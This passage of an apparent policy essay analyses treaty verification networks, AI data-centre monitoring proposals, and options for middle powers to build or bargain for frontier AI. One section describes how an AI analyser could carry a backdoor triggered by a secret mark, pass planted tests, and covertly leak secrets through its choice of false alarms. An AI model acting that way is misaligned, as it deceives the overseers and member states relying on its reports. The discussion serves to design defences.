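Only about nine laboratories face an inspection, and roughly four in ten inspections would find a violator. But each step that protects innocent laboratories also lets some violators escape, so the system misses more than a quarter of them.

The 1 percent figure applies to a single scan. If the analyser scanned every month and made its mistakes independently each time, it would flag more than 11 percent of innocent laboratories at least once in a year. In practice it would probably keep flagging the same unusual laboratories, so the yearly figure would fall between the two. Members should therefore agree on a limit per year instead of per scan.

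Redaction also protects a site less well against a country with good intelligence. An American panel member might recognise laboratory 4,217 from its purchases, or describe the file to colleagues at home who could identify it.

### Who controls the filter

The country that trains the analyser could train it to overlook violations by that country's own laboratories. Other members can test for this by planting fake evidence, such as invented records of a weapons programme, in each country's data. Suppose they plant 10 test cases in the American data. An unbiased analyser that catches 90 percent of violators would miss four or more of them only about 1 percent of the time. An analyser that catches only 60 percent of American violators would miss four or more about 62 percent of the time. A few rounds of testing should therefore expose even moderate favouritism.

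Planted cases are much worse at finding a backdoor. A developer could train the model to ignore any record that contains a secret mark, such as an unusual order number. The model would then pass every test written by people who did not know the mark. A second analyser, trained by a rival country, would be a better defence. If an alert from either analyser counted and their mistakes were independent, the two would together catch 99 percent of violators and raise about 204 alerts. But models built in similar ways tend to fail on the same cases, so the real gain would be smaller. Every update could also introduce a new backdoor, so several governments should have to test and sign each update, as Petrie and colleagues suggest for the rules on chips.

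A leak would be even harder to notice. About 100 of the alerts in the example are false alarms, and nobody expects to explain them all. The choice of which 100 innocent laboratories to flag can carry about 800 bits of information, roughly 100 characters of text. An analyser designed to leak could use that choice to send its maker a company's secret while its accuracy stayed exactly as promised. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) finds a similar problem in a mathematical model of AI systems that question each other. Small changes in their answers can reveal more and more hidden information over a long exchange while hardly affecting their performance. The paper suggests shorter exchanges, less precise answers and restricted access to the record, but each of these could also make the oversight less accurate.

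Some checks require physical tests as well as computation. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of an AI-designed drug, which a buyer can confirm only with a laboratory test. Ideally, the check would be quick and reveal nothing beyond its result, but earlier theoretical work had found limits on quick checks of this kind, even when privacy is not required. An alert about a suspicious laboratory raises the same difficulty, since someone eventually has to take a sample.

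The filter may also miss a new kind of threat. An analyser trained to notice large fermenters might ignore a weapons programme that used none. If it missed all five violators, 20 random inspections a year would have only about a 1 percent chance of finding one. The network could keep the data sealed and scan it again with a better model, but Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that governments must also consider what a rival's future AI could infer from stored data. Deleting the data after a few years would be a compromise. During those years, the first hint of a new threat would probably come from a whistleblower or an intelligence agency, and the United States has the largest intelligence agencies.

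Once the United States knew a laboratory's name, it could also act on an alert alone, without a vote. Members could reduce this advantage by releasing the name only when inspectors are ready to travel and by giving every member the inspectors' findings. They could not remove it, because the shared network's rules do not bind a country's own intelligence services.

Too much filtering is also dangerous, because other members who saw only a red light could not check an American claim about what triggered it, whereas NORSAR could check the claim about China. A sensible rule would keep the data sealed for ordinary alerts but release the relevant evidence to every member before any vote on punishment. The accused country would lose some secrets, but only once the members had a specific reason to ask for them.

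### Monitoring AI data centres

Recent treaty drafts would apply a similar scheme to AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. It would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and would require any group of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, to be in a monitored facility.

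The overseers need to know whether a data centre carried out a forbidden run, but they do not need the customers' data or the developer's methods. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would tap the cables of a computing cluster and record the traffic in a form that both sides could trust. Inspectors could then pick periods at random, have a sealed computer repeat the declared work, and compare the results. If 5 percent of the periods contained undeclared work, checking 60 of them would give about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. The device is still a schematic design, and the proposal does not cover undeclared data centres.

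Until such methods work, the drafts rely on people. Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, and they acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. A closely related draft treaty, on a website about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has stricter rules for testing models. Under its *Article XIII*, an international agency would run the tests and could give governments a summary of the results, but governments would not get the models themselves unless the owner agreed.

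Daley points out that a long series of reports confirming only that a laboratory has kept to the rules might still show how often it runs experiments, especially if a rival combines them with satellite images and job advertisements. He therefore wants designers to measure what each check reveals and to let the inspected country see what the monitors collected and kept. He cites work that reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but doubts anyone has shown that this can be done for a whole treaty against a hostile state.

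Daley also describes how a better monitor can make agreement harder. If AI can infer more from the same data, the inspected country will offer less of it. The other side then has more doubts about compliance, and politicians who oppose the treaty will use those doubts to demand more intrusive inspections. In 1963 Moscow offered three inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Each government based its number on how much doubt and how much spying it could accept, not on seismology. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

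Hidden data centres are a bigger problem than leaks. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and found that finding undeclared chips is the part most likely to fail. A program that searched satellite images for data centres found every known site in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

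The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach the proposed limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations. It assumes that the chips run at 40 percent of the maximum speed given in If Anyone Builds It's *Article II*.

| Hidden H100 chips | Time to reach the limit | Chance of detection from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | Almost none |
| 100 | 10 months | Very low, since they fit in a shipping container |
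| 1,000 | 29 days | Low, since the cooling equipment looks ordinary |
| 10,000 | 3 days | Good, unless the owner hides the site |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | High, since such a site is hard to hide |

A cheater could therefore pass the limit within a month at a site that satellites would probably miss. One such run would not give a country a decisive lead, because the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already been trained with about four times as much computing by early 2025. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, after five years a run at the limit could achieve what once took 243 times as much computing, so they would also restrict research.

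National intelligence is the main way to find hidden sites. In the treaty proposed in *If Anyone Builds It*, *Article X* calls the members' own information gathering a key source for the agency, and *Article II* includes cyber and signals capabilities in the permitted means. In effect, the treaty would approve some of the spying that weaker members fear, as long as its purpose was verification. Inspectors would have to be acceptable to both the inspected country and the accuser, and would pass on only what mattered to the treaty. These rules would not filter what American or Chinese agencies had learned before making the accusation.

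A majority of the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection, and the inspected country would have to grant access within 24 hours. No country would face more than 20 inspections a year. Scher and colleagues would start the council with only two members, the United States and China. A majority would then require both votes, so each could block any inspection of itself unless the rules kept a country from voting on its own case. Together they could order inspections of everyone else. The council would also largely control the filter, because under Article III of *If Anyone Builds It* it would appoint and could dismiss the agency's head, who proposes changes to the monitoring rules.

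Scher and colleagues count the loss of the American lead in AI among this design's drawbacks, so the simple fear of American dominance does not fit it. Other countries would instead face joint control by two powers. They could ask for council seats and for a rule like the test-ban treaty's, which requires 30 of 51 votes. New chips are much easier to track than old ones because the supply is concentrated, and any tracking scheme needs the cooperation of countries such as the Netherlands and South Korea. This gives other countries some leverage. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open who should run the system.

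### Open sensors

Some technologists would rather open the monitoring equipment itself to inspection. In 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for devices whose hardware and software anyone can check. He applied this to sensors in public places, including those that detect crime or disease. Citizens would have a legal right to pick a device at random, take it apart and confirm that it collected only what its published design allowed. University computing clubs could do this as an exercise.

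The Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit, has explored a similar future in which many local groups run defensive technology and share warnings about threats such as new diseases. Both ideas are proposals. Engineers have built open-source sensors and computers, but no group of states runs a security network on this principle.

A right to open the equipment would have made the American operation in Iraq much riskier, because any member could have found the hidden receivers. It would also help protect members from a supplier that added a remote switch. But a cheat could learn from a published design what the sensors cannot detect, and an open device still needs rules on who may see its data. A network of air samplers could publish everything it found about a new virus, while data from samplers inside a vaccine factory would still need to be filtered.

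Cheap open sensors could also help countries act on alerts. A country without satellites could place its own samplers near its borders, or send a team with portable ones if a neighbour agreed to a visit. In the earlier example of two countries sharing a network, the weaker one narrowed the gap if it could confirm about a third of the correct alerts. Sensors it could build, check and repair itself would bring it closer to that figure without making it dependent on an American supplier.

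## Building or bargaining without American leadership

Governments that fear American control could build a frontier model together without the United States, or use the parts of the AI supply chain they control to get better terms from it. Either way, a shared project would still have to run on American chips, even if it were designed to escape American power.

### The blueprint for bridge powers

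Abecassis and colleagues do not list the bridge powers that would join their partnership. Their economic case is that countries can split the cost of training a model, which is the same whether one country or ten will use the result. The cost of using the model grows with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use. They project that the most expensive training run in 2028 will cost $6.6 billion, which ten equal partners could cover with $660 million each.

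The projection extrapolates from past trends. The leading training run cost about $480 million in 2025, and costs had been growing 2.4-fold a year. The leading chip cluster cost about $3 billion and would cost $20.6 billion by 2028 if trends continued. Abecassis and colleagues urge caution about these figures and cite a forecast that clusters will cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028.

They count on European machines, built or planned, for computing power. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 AI chips, and the EU plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. They also point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But a Canadian working for an American company counts towards the 87, so these researchers are only potential recruits for the partnership.

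Members would concentrate the work in a few core facilities. Appointed leaders would run the project with considerable freedom, overseen by the member states. The founders would decide the voting rules and whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly.

Abecassis and colleagues claim that such a partnership can produce frontier models. Their best evidence is that DeepSeek and Mistral came fairly close to the frontier while spending less than the leaders. This shows that a well-run project can get near the frontier, but not that it can produce a frontier model. They also argue that the partnership would be worth having even if it fell short, because it would train people and build infrastructure. But they acknowledge that only a model that competes at the frontier would make members less vulnerable to dependence.

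### A European CERN for AI

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, gives a more definite plan for an institution. The institution would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres.

The legal form would be a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body for research partnerships between governments and companies. Its main advantage is that it can be set up quickly. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, was operating 10 months after it was proposed, whereas a new treaty organisation would probably take years. But a new Joint Undertaking could also have trouble finding staff. EuroHPC struggled to recruit specialists and had only 36 staff at the time of the EU auditors' report on 2023.

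The founders would be EU and neighbouring states, plus trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would have votes and access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would pay less and could use only cloud products and less sensitive research. Votes on a board of national representatives would depend partly on investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority.

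Hoos and Irgens, who lead a confederation of European AI laboratories, have a stricter idea of what counts as a "CERN for AI". The original CERN rests on a treaty, takes only public money and is independent of the European Commission. A Joint Undertaking with private funders would lack the first two features and might lack the third. It could start within a year, but a change of policy in Brussels could undo it more easily than a body founded by treaty. A treaty is therefore safer for a government worried about lasting control, but one that takes five years to negotiate might take effect after the important decisions have been made.

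The EU has so far funded something much looser. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in February 2025 that she had launched the idea of a CERN for AI. The initiatives that followed were the gigafactories and AI for Science, which is largely a set of research grants. Hoos and Irgens accuse the Commission of "playing with words", and they seem right on the substance. Abecassis and colleagues count more than €20 billion in European commitments to AI computing facilities, but Europe has not created a laboratory with the authority to use them for one large project.

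The June 2026 cut-off strengthened the political case. Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said it "underlines the need for Europe's technological sovereignty" and called for the swift adoption of new measures, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk' after US AI order* (2026). The Commission had proposed them about ten days earlier. They would favour European firms in the most sensitive public contracts for cloud computing and AI, and the American ambassador objected to Europe trying to "decouple" (Dawn's *Envoy warns EU to side with US in 'AI war' with China* (2026)). The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* points out that many of the provisions will probably not take effect until after President Trump leaves office. The measures govern whom governments buy from and do not commit anyone to building a frontier model.

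### Several laboratories instead of one

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, co-signed the blueprint, but in a 2023 Journal of Democracy article he had proposed a less centralised approach, a network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies. The laboratories would have public money and multilateral oversight, and would work on safe AI and on defences against dangerous systems. If one laboratory lost control of its AI, or its country's government turned authoritarian, the others could respond.

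This deals directly with the problem of the host, since no country would have the only copy of the research. The drawback is that the laboratories would duplicate each other's work. If five laboratories split a budget equally and each trained its own model, each could afford a run one-fifth as large. With frontier runs growing 2.4 times a year, a budget that could pay for one frontier run would instead pay for five runs the size of the frontier about 1.8 years earlier.

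The laboratories could avoid most of this cost by training one base model together and giving each laboratory a copy to develop. No single host could then take the model away from the others, though it could be stolen from any of the five. The network also makes more sense for Bengio's purpose than for commercial competition, because much safety research does not need the world's largest model.

### What catching up would cost

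*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), written just after the June order, puts the cost of reaching the frontier far higher, at about $500 billion over four years. Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, admits that his figures could be well off but is fairly confident of their order of magnitude.

| Item | Estimated cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, in data centres | $275–300 billion |
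| Energy subsidies and payments to affected regions and workers | $80 billion |
| Staff, including about 3,000 engineers | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies and teams | $25 billion |
| Renting and taking over computers until the new ones are ready | $25 billion |
| Power generation and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

Much of the difference between Leicht's assessment and the blueprint comes from what they include. Abecassis and colleagues estimate the cost of single training runs and clusters, and they note that leading companies may undertake several such projects a year. Leicht also includes the experiments that precede a successful run, the computing power for AI agents that write the project's code, and the political effort needed to keep voters' support.

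The European plan would spend roughly €10–12 billion a year and Leicht's about $125 billion. American companies expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. A joint project would not need to match that sum, because much of it pays for serving customers. But even if Europe completes the five gigafactories and fills them with the latest chips, they would provide only about a sixth of the chips in Leicht's estimate. The European plan looks large enough for a strong research institute but too small for a lasting place at the frontier.

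The larger sum is affordable in principle, at about half a percent of the yearly output of the EU, Canada and Australia, the three members Leicht thinks most likely to join at short notice. He still expects it won't happen, because finance ministries would have to take on the debt for a speculative project that Washington might try to stop.

### American chips, American agents and open models

The blueprint acknowledges in its notes that computing power in practice means American chips. An American government willing to cut off foreign access to a model could also block the sale of the chips needed to build a comparable one. Leicht thinks Nvidia's interests offer some protection, because the company wants many customers and has more influence in Washington than Anthropic does. That protection could disappear once the project began to succeed and American intelligence agencies took it seriously.

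The project would also need American AI agents to write much of its code until it had its own, and Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier models. Leicht thinks the project could deploy a frontier model about two years after launch if all went well, but the frontier may be moving faster by then. If AI speeds up AI research, even a well-funded project could fall further behind each year. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that the leader's advantage can then only grow. That claim is too strong because followers can steal or copy techniques.

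Open-weight models weaken the case for spending so much. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that these models trail the best closed models by three months for some abilities and by more than six months overall. *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (Caffarra, 2026) says that by November 2026 open models, particularly Chinese ones, had significantly narrowed the gap and were gaining users in both Europe and the United States. Nobody can withdraw a model that a ministry has already downloaded, a protection that Anthropic's foreign customers lacked in June.

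Access to future versions is less certain, because a government could stop its companies from publishing weights. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press for this as models become more dangerous. If Europe relied on Chinese releases, its access to new versions would depend on the Chinese government, although losing future releases would do less harm than losing a service already in use.

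Leicht dismisses a joint project that aims to stay a few months behind the frontier. He argues that its models will not be good enough if Washington cuts off access to the best ones, and that countries can import the best ones if it does not. The June order fell between these cases. Access disappeared and came back within three weeks, and a slightly older model under local control would have covered the gap. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht himself recommends combining domestic models below the frontier with import deals from several suppliers, which would provide much the same protection.

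### Where a joint model pays

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) argues that whether to build depends on two things nobody can yet predict: the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap ones. The table gives the paper's four scenarios, with a judgement of what each would mean for a joint model.

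| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Adopt for Advantage: a joint model adds little, since cheap models are nearly as good | Tiered Access: a joint model is valuable, and there is time to build it |
| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die: adapting the economy quickly matters more than owning a model | Chokepoint World: a joint model is most valuable and hardest to build |

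In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group has AI systems that others cannot copy, and the United States has both the motive and the means to restrict access to them. Winter-Levy and his co-authors suggest that the best option for some middle powers in this scenario may be to hold a position in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off.

A joint project could still be worth attempting in that world. A $500 billion project breaks even if its chance of success times the value of success is at least $500 billion. That requires a 50 percent chance if success is worth $1 trillion, but only 10 percent if success protects members from a $5 trillion loss. The case for building is surest under Tiered Access, where the model is worth having and the frontier stays within reach. But governments have to start building before they know which scenario they are in, and delay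 does the most harm in the scenario where they most need a model.

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz 2026), published in December, sorts possible futures differently, by whether models become interchangeable and how much capital it takes to make them. In one of its four futures, there are many specialised frontiers and entry costs are low, so the European plan or Bengio's network could do well without anything like $500 billion. In another, models are as interchangeable as crude oil but very expensive to produce. Buyers could then switch suppliers if one cut them off, so owning a model would matter less than keeping several sellers in business.

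In late October 2026, Winter-Levy and his co-authors still described pooling resources for a frontier model as something some people advocate. They found that many governments had yet to make any serious move.

### Bargaining with chokepoints

After the June shutdown, Judith Dada sketched a bargaining coalition in the Economist, according to guywj in *The Future's Not Set*. The Netherlands would contribute ASML's lithography machines, South Korea its memory chips and Japan its chipmaking equipment. Canada and Norway have energy, Germany has industrial data, and Britain has talent and security expertise. Any one of these might provide little leverage alone, but together they could secure access to American models.

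Leicht proposes using the same assets as a "coercion shield" for the joint project. If Washington stopped chip sales to the project, its members would withhold machines, materials and perhaps memory chips that American AI companies need. This is a modest demand, since the United States would only have to keep selling. A shortage of inputs would quickly hurt Nvidia, giving it a reason to lobby for the coalition.

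Leicht doubts that South Korea, Japan or the United Kingdom would reliably join, because they need American security guarantees. Without South Korea and Japan, the coalition would lose the memory chips and much of the equipment, and its shield would depend mainly on ASML. Withholding ASML's machines would also hurt TSMC, which makes the chips the project wants to buy. ASML also makes the light source for its most advanced machines in San Diego, where American law applies.

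Washington could try to buy off members one at a time. Suppose six countries each have an 80 percent chance of refusing such an offer. If the coalition needs all six, it has only a 26 percent chance of surviving. If any one country's chokepoint is enough to deter Washington, the chance that at least one country refuses is above 99.9 percent. Bargaining is therefore more likely to survive such offers than a joint project that needs everyone's money, as long as the last country holding out can bear American retaliation alone. One defection would probably encourage others, though, so the second figure is too optimistic. Leicht proposes that members commit most of their money and equipment in advance, in a form that a defector could not take back.

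Forethought recommends cooperating with Washington instead. In a newsletter on middle powers, it argues that the United States needs these countries to beat China, so they should help and secure continued access to frontier AI in return. Forethought acknowledges that securing this access is the hard part, because it is unclear what Britain could do if the United States took the help and then refused access.

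Countries that control chokepoints are more likely to gain access than a vote. The United States gives up little by continuing to sell to them, and its companies earn money, whereas a vote would limit its freedom to decide. A country that wants a vote would have to insist on it before the United States had stockpiled the equipment it needed from that country.

### Alliance or vassalage

Leicht regards the joint project as a last resort and would rather make the American AI industry depend on America's allies. In his essay *Alliance Engine*, he proposes that American laboratories supply the models and European manufacturers supply industrial data, factories and expertise. Governments would use subsidies and looser rules on industrial data to encourage joint ventures. Each side would need the other, so neither could take all the gains.

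The competition economist Cristina Caffarra replied on 19 October, in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), that this would be "just more dependency, moved down a level from the cloud into the factory". She argues that gains go to the side with more bargaining power, and that bargaining power depends on what each side could do without the other. A factory that has built its processes around one company's model, on that company's preferred cloud, has no alternative. She thinks contracts will not protect it, because circumstances change and few contracts are enforceable in the long run.

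A simple bargaining model with invented numbers helps distinguish the two positions. Suppose a European manufacturer and an American supplier can create 100 units of value together, and each has a fallback if talks fail. If they reach a deal, each receives the value of its fallback plus half of the remaining units.

| Situation | Manufacturer's fallback | Supplier's fallback | Manufacturer's share |
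|---|---|---|---|
| Before integration | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Only the manufacturer becomes dependent | 10 | 20 | 45 |
| Both become dependent | 10 | 0 | 55 |
| The manufacturer keeps an open model ready | 35 | 20 | 57.5 |

Caffarra is right about the second row, and Leicht's argument depends on the third. The second seems more likely for a single firm, because an American laboratory has thousands of customers and losing one factory would hardly affect it. Losing all of German industry might, so Leicht's argument works better if governments or trade associations negotiate for many firms together.

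Caffarra supports her case with Europe's experience of search engines and app stores. European businesses built on those platforms expecting fair terms, because an app store needs apps. But a store with two million apps does not need any particular one, and the platforms kept most of the power. In her November article, she adds that a model deeply integrated into a company would take in its trade secrets, prices and correspondence, and doubts that the information would stay local.

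The precedent is persuasive, though the market for models has so far been more competitive than the market for app stores. Caffarra's own evidence about open models supports the other side, because a manufacturer that could switch to one within weeks would keep most of its bargaining power, as in the last row. So both of them could perhaps accept integration on the condition that firms keep their data in a form another model can use and regularly test the replacement. Caffarra's preferred answer, a European stack of computing and software, would give stronger protection but still begin with imported chips.

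### Cooperation short of a joint model

Other proposals would require less of governments. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) accepts that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, and recommends pooling only what needs scale. Countries would also open their public contracts to one another's AI companies, which could give firms such as Mistral and Cohere a larger market without a new treaty organisation. But the EU plans to favour European suppliers, which could shut out Canadian and Korean firms unless it extends the preference to them.

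Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four approaches, including specialising in one part of the supply chain and aligning with one of the two AI superpowers. A country that specialises aims to become indispensable, while one that aligns accepts dependence in return for access. A country could do both, as the Netherlands and South Korea largely do already.

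Researchers at the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) in Cambridge favour small, trusted coalitions of countries with different strengths. One of their examples is Vietnam's plan to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing from 1 to 8 percent in ten years. Another is the British government's investment in Isomorphic Labs, an AI drug-design company, though Isomorphic belongs to Google's American parent company, Alphabet.

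These measures are cheap and do some good even if other countries drop out. They could give governments more suppliers and more bargaining power the next time access is lost, though they would not have restored anyone's access in June 2026.

### A new dominant member

The members of a project without the United States would still be unequal. If the EU, Canada and Australia founded one and voted in proportion to the size of their economies, the EU would have a little over 80 percent of the votes. That is a larger share than the United States had in Intelsat, and enough to pass any decision alone, even under a two-thirds rule. Adding the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea would reduce the EU's share to just under 60 percent. The EU would then need a partner for a two-thirds majority but could still block any decision.

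The EU's member states often disagree. If they voted separately, Germany would be the largest member of the smaller coalition, with about 20 percent. Canada would be much safer that way than if the EU cast a single vote, so it should settle how EU members will vote before joining.

Abecassis and colleagues argue that a partnership would find it harder than a single state to withhold its technology, because members with different interests would rarely agree on a ban. This is plausible when a ban would hurt a member, but the members might all be content to exclude outsiders. Leicht would sell other countries guaranteed access one level below the coalition's, without full votes. Petropoulos and colleagues would give partial members no votes, and might let the founders block changes that the wider membership wanted. A government in Africa or South Asia would benefit from having a third supplier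 to choose from, but would have hardly more say over the technology than it has now.

A third centre of frontier AI would spread power among the strongest countries. It would also add a competitor to any race, and one more party would have to sign any agreement to slow down.

### Monitoring without the United States

Without American participation, a group of countries can train a model if it can get the chips, but it cannot monitor AI worldwide. Most AI compute is in the United States, so a network that monitored data centres only in other countries would miss most of it. The United States also hosts more than 30 of the nuclear test-ban network's facilities, and losing its satellites and intelligence would leave gaps that middle powers could not fill for years.

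Some networks, such as those for sharing disease samples and warnings, would suffer less if a large country stayed out, because the remaining members can still protect one another. However, an outbreak that began in that country might reach them before any warning.

A joint model project could damage monitoring indirectly. Leicht expects Washington to respond to such a project with pressure in other areas, including security cooperation. Countries that rely on American intelligence to confirm an alert could lose access to it because of a dispute over chips.

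However, the United States can participate without leading. It contributes stations and money to the test-ban organisation, which has its data centre in Vienna, but does not run it. For AI, middle powers could own the analysis centre, choose its staff and train its models. They could invite the United States to supply data and accept inspections on the same terms as everyone else. They would have to persuade a government that has rejected global governance of AI, but they could build the centre first with the sensors they have and let the United States join later.
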